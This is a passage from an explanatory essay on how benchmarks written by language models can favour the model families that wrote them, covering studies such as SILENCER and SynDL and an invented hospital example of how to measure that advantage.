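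Expert review does not remove the handicap, because a medically sound question may have been included only because GPT-5 got it wrong. Medical experts checked 299 of the 3,390 questions and confirmed 215, of which 211 were unique. If the unchecked questions are equally reliable, about 870 of them are faulty. Review is still especially important for such tests, because selecting questions by failure probably raises the share of faulty ones, since a good model will appear to fail whenever the supposed mistake is actually correct. Phang and colleagues similarly found that their filtered tests contained more questions on which human annotators disagreed.

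A hospital that wants difficult queries can instead select them using a model outside the comparison. It can also keep its own assistant's failures as a separate set to check whether the next version fixes them. Some of those failures will have happened by chance, so the next version is likely to do better on that set even if it is no better overall.

### Reasoning tests that favoured their authors

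Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, did find self-bias. They had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write questions and reference answers in mathematics, a broad range of exam subjects and common sense. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's score by the mean score of a group of reference models:

self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on a human-written test

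In the first experiment, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 on exam subjects. These figures are fractions of the reference models' average score, so if that average is 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 is about six percentage points. In a later experiment, self-bias was 0.12 in mathematics, 0.08 on exam subjects and 0.11 in common sense.

The human-written tests are an imperfect baseline because they are public, so models may have been trained on them. Such training would make a model's self-bias look smaller and other models' self-bias look larger. The researchers found signs that some models had been trained on these tests.

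The researchers also tried to separate the effects of wording, topics and wrong answers. To test wording, they had each model reword human-written questions. To test topics, they had OpenAI's o3-mini reword and answer the questions that each model had written. To test wrong answers, they had each model supply the reference answers to human-written questions.

| Source of self-bias | Mathematics | Exam subjects |
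|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of topics | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The three mathematics figures add up to more than the total of 0.103, so the causes overlap, but wrong reference answers clearly matter most. o3-mini judged about 12% of the original mathematics reference answers to be wrong. These errors raise the score of the model that wrote the test, because it tends to repeat them when it takes the test. With reference models averaging 60%, topics and wording together would add less than three points to its score in mathematics and less than one on exam subjects.

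The remedy has two parts. The generators first improve the questions by pooling their topic lists, rewording one another's questions and reconsidering their answers after seeing the others' attempts. This reduced self-bias in mathematics only from 0.12 to 0.10. The second part combines questions from several generators into one test, which reduced self-bias to 0.02. Giving more weight to generators whose tests agreed with the combined results lowered it to 0.014. The correlation between models' scores on the synthetic and human-written tests rose from 0.79 to 0.94.

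When the generators wrote equal shares of the mathematics questions, self-bias fell from 0.031 with three generators to 0.008 with seven. Much of this drop occurs because a model that wrote a seventh of the questions can benefit from only that seventh.

Using several model families to dilute the advantage doesn't help a family that wrote no questions. If GPT, Claude and Gemini models write the hospital's test, assistants from all three families share the advantage and an assistant based on Llama gets none. A fair test uses questions written by every family being compared, or by none of them. If most of the generators share a misconception, weighting by agreement penalises the one that got the answer right.

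### Two readings of the same search data

Language models can supply both the queries for a search test and the relevance labels, which record how well each passage answers a query. In *SynDL*, Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 label 637,063 pairs of queries and passages, then ranked 37 search systems from 2019 by GPT-4's labels and by human ones. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.857, so about 93% of pairs of systems came out in the same order. This is good evidence for using GPT-4 to label relevance, but it does not show whether model-written queries are fair.

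The researchers checked that separately, using systems from 2023 and queries written by GPT-4 and T5, an older Google model. They plotted each system's score on these queries against its score on the original test and saw no advantage for systems built on GPT models.

A year later, mostly the same team came to a different conclusion in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*. The paper examined 82 queries from the 2023 test, including 18 written by GPT-4 and 13 by T5, and reported that GPT-based systems had an advantage on GPT-4's queries. This finding also rests on reading plots. The paper's regression doesn't test it, because it has no term for GPT-based systems on GPT-4's queries.

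The regression is more informative about labelling than about query writing. When GPT-4 supplied the labels instead of people, GPT-based systems gained an extra 0.032 on one measure of search quality, which runs from 0 to 1. The extra gain on a second measure was 0.018 and not significant. GPT-4's queries also raised scores for search systems in general, by 0.030 and 0.059, which makes a test easier but doesn't necessarily favour any system. A simple reanalysis could add the missing term for whether GPT-4's queries favour GPT-based systems, but with only 18 of those queries, a few unusual ones could create or hide an advantage.

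### Why the results differ

| Study | Who decided what was correct | Who took the test | Advantage for the generator's family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumarappan and colleagues | Hidden code checks | Newer relatives of the generators | None detected |
| Yoa and colleagues | The generator | The generators and their relatives | Perhaps two points in first drafts, none clear in finished tests |
| Yuan and colleagues | The generator | The generators | Clear |
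| Xu and colleagues | The generator or an automatic measure | The generators | Large in languages the models write poorly |
| Rahmani and colleagues and the follow-up | People or GPT-4 | Systems built on GPT models | Conflicting |

The clearest advantages appeared when a model wrote the test, decided which answers were correct and then took the test itself. The only study that independently checked every answer and tested no model on its own questions found no advantage. However, the studies also differ in subject, language and the age of the models, and none changed these conditions one at a time. The best evidence that the reference answers cause the advantage is the breakdown by Yuan and colleagues, in which wrong answers had several times the effect of topics or wording.

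How closely the models are related probably matters as well. GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 have the same developer but are about two years apart, and they may have fewer tendencies in common than two copies of the same model. The model family may also matter, since Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT and Claude judges favoured output from related models but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

These findings are fairly encouraging for the invented hospital. Its physicians decide the correct level of urgency, which removes the largest known source of self-bias from that part of the test. The remaining advantage from topics and wording is likely to be small in English. But the LLM judge that marks the full replies could still favour models from its own family.

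Using an outside judge does not fully solve the problem, though. In *DevBench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the relevance and helpfulness of code from models unrelated to it. It ranked Mistral Medium 3.5 first, but that model came sixth when the code was run.

### How to measure a family advantage

To measure the advantage directly, the hospital needs several generators to write queries from the same plan. For instance, GPT, Claude and Gemini models could each write 400 queries and the hospital's nurses another 200. Physicians would set the urgency levels without knowing who wrote each query, and every assistant would answer every set of queries. The results could look like this invented example.

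| Assistant's family | GPT's queries | Claude's queries | Gemini's queries | Nurses' queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 90% | 86% | 85% | 84% |
| Claude | 85% | 87% | 84% | 83% |
| Gemini | 82% | 82% | 84% | 80% |

The three assistants average 87% on queries from their own family and 84% on the other model-written queries, so the family advantage is three percentage points. Differences in the assistants' ability and in the difficulty of each generator's queries cancel out because each assistant and each generator makes up the same share of both averages. If the hospital tested two GPT assistants and one Claude assistant, it would need a regression to correct for these differences.

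Reporting results for each query set separately also helps in choosing an assistant. The GPT assistant scores five points higher than the Claude assistant on queries written by GPT models and one point lower on queries written by Claude models. The fairest estimate of the difference is the GPT assistant's one-point lead on the two sets that neither model family wrote.

The nurses' queries are needed because the other three sets cannot show an advantage that all language models share. Every assistant in the example does worse on the nurses' queries, so the model-written ones may be too easy. The nurses might also have chosen harder cases, so they need to work from the same plan.

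Using several generators can expose other faults. In *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity*, Kern (2026) tested a system in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads case notes and a fixed set of rules decides whether a patient qualifies for a cancer trial. Claude, Gemini and Grok each wrote 30 cases. The system's decisions disagreed with the answer key on more than half of Grok's cases, because the rules accepted "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer", which Grok sometimes used. Initial testing had used only Claude's cases, so testing with a single generator might have missed the fault.

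After Kern corrected the rule, the system got all 90 cases right. He took the equal scores as a check that the system did not favour Claude's cases, but a test cannot show an advantage if the system makes no mistakes. The queries have to be hard enough that the assistants get some wrong.

The test also needs enough queries. With 400 from each generator and assistants that are right about 85% of the time, the estimated family advantage has a margin of error of up to 2.5 points, so the three points in the example would be barely distinguishable from chance. Reducing the margin to one point could take about 2,450 queries per generator, or more than 7,000 in total for physicians to label. Few hospitals could afford that, so most would do better to choose a generator from a family they are not testing and spend the physicians' time on the answers.
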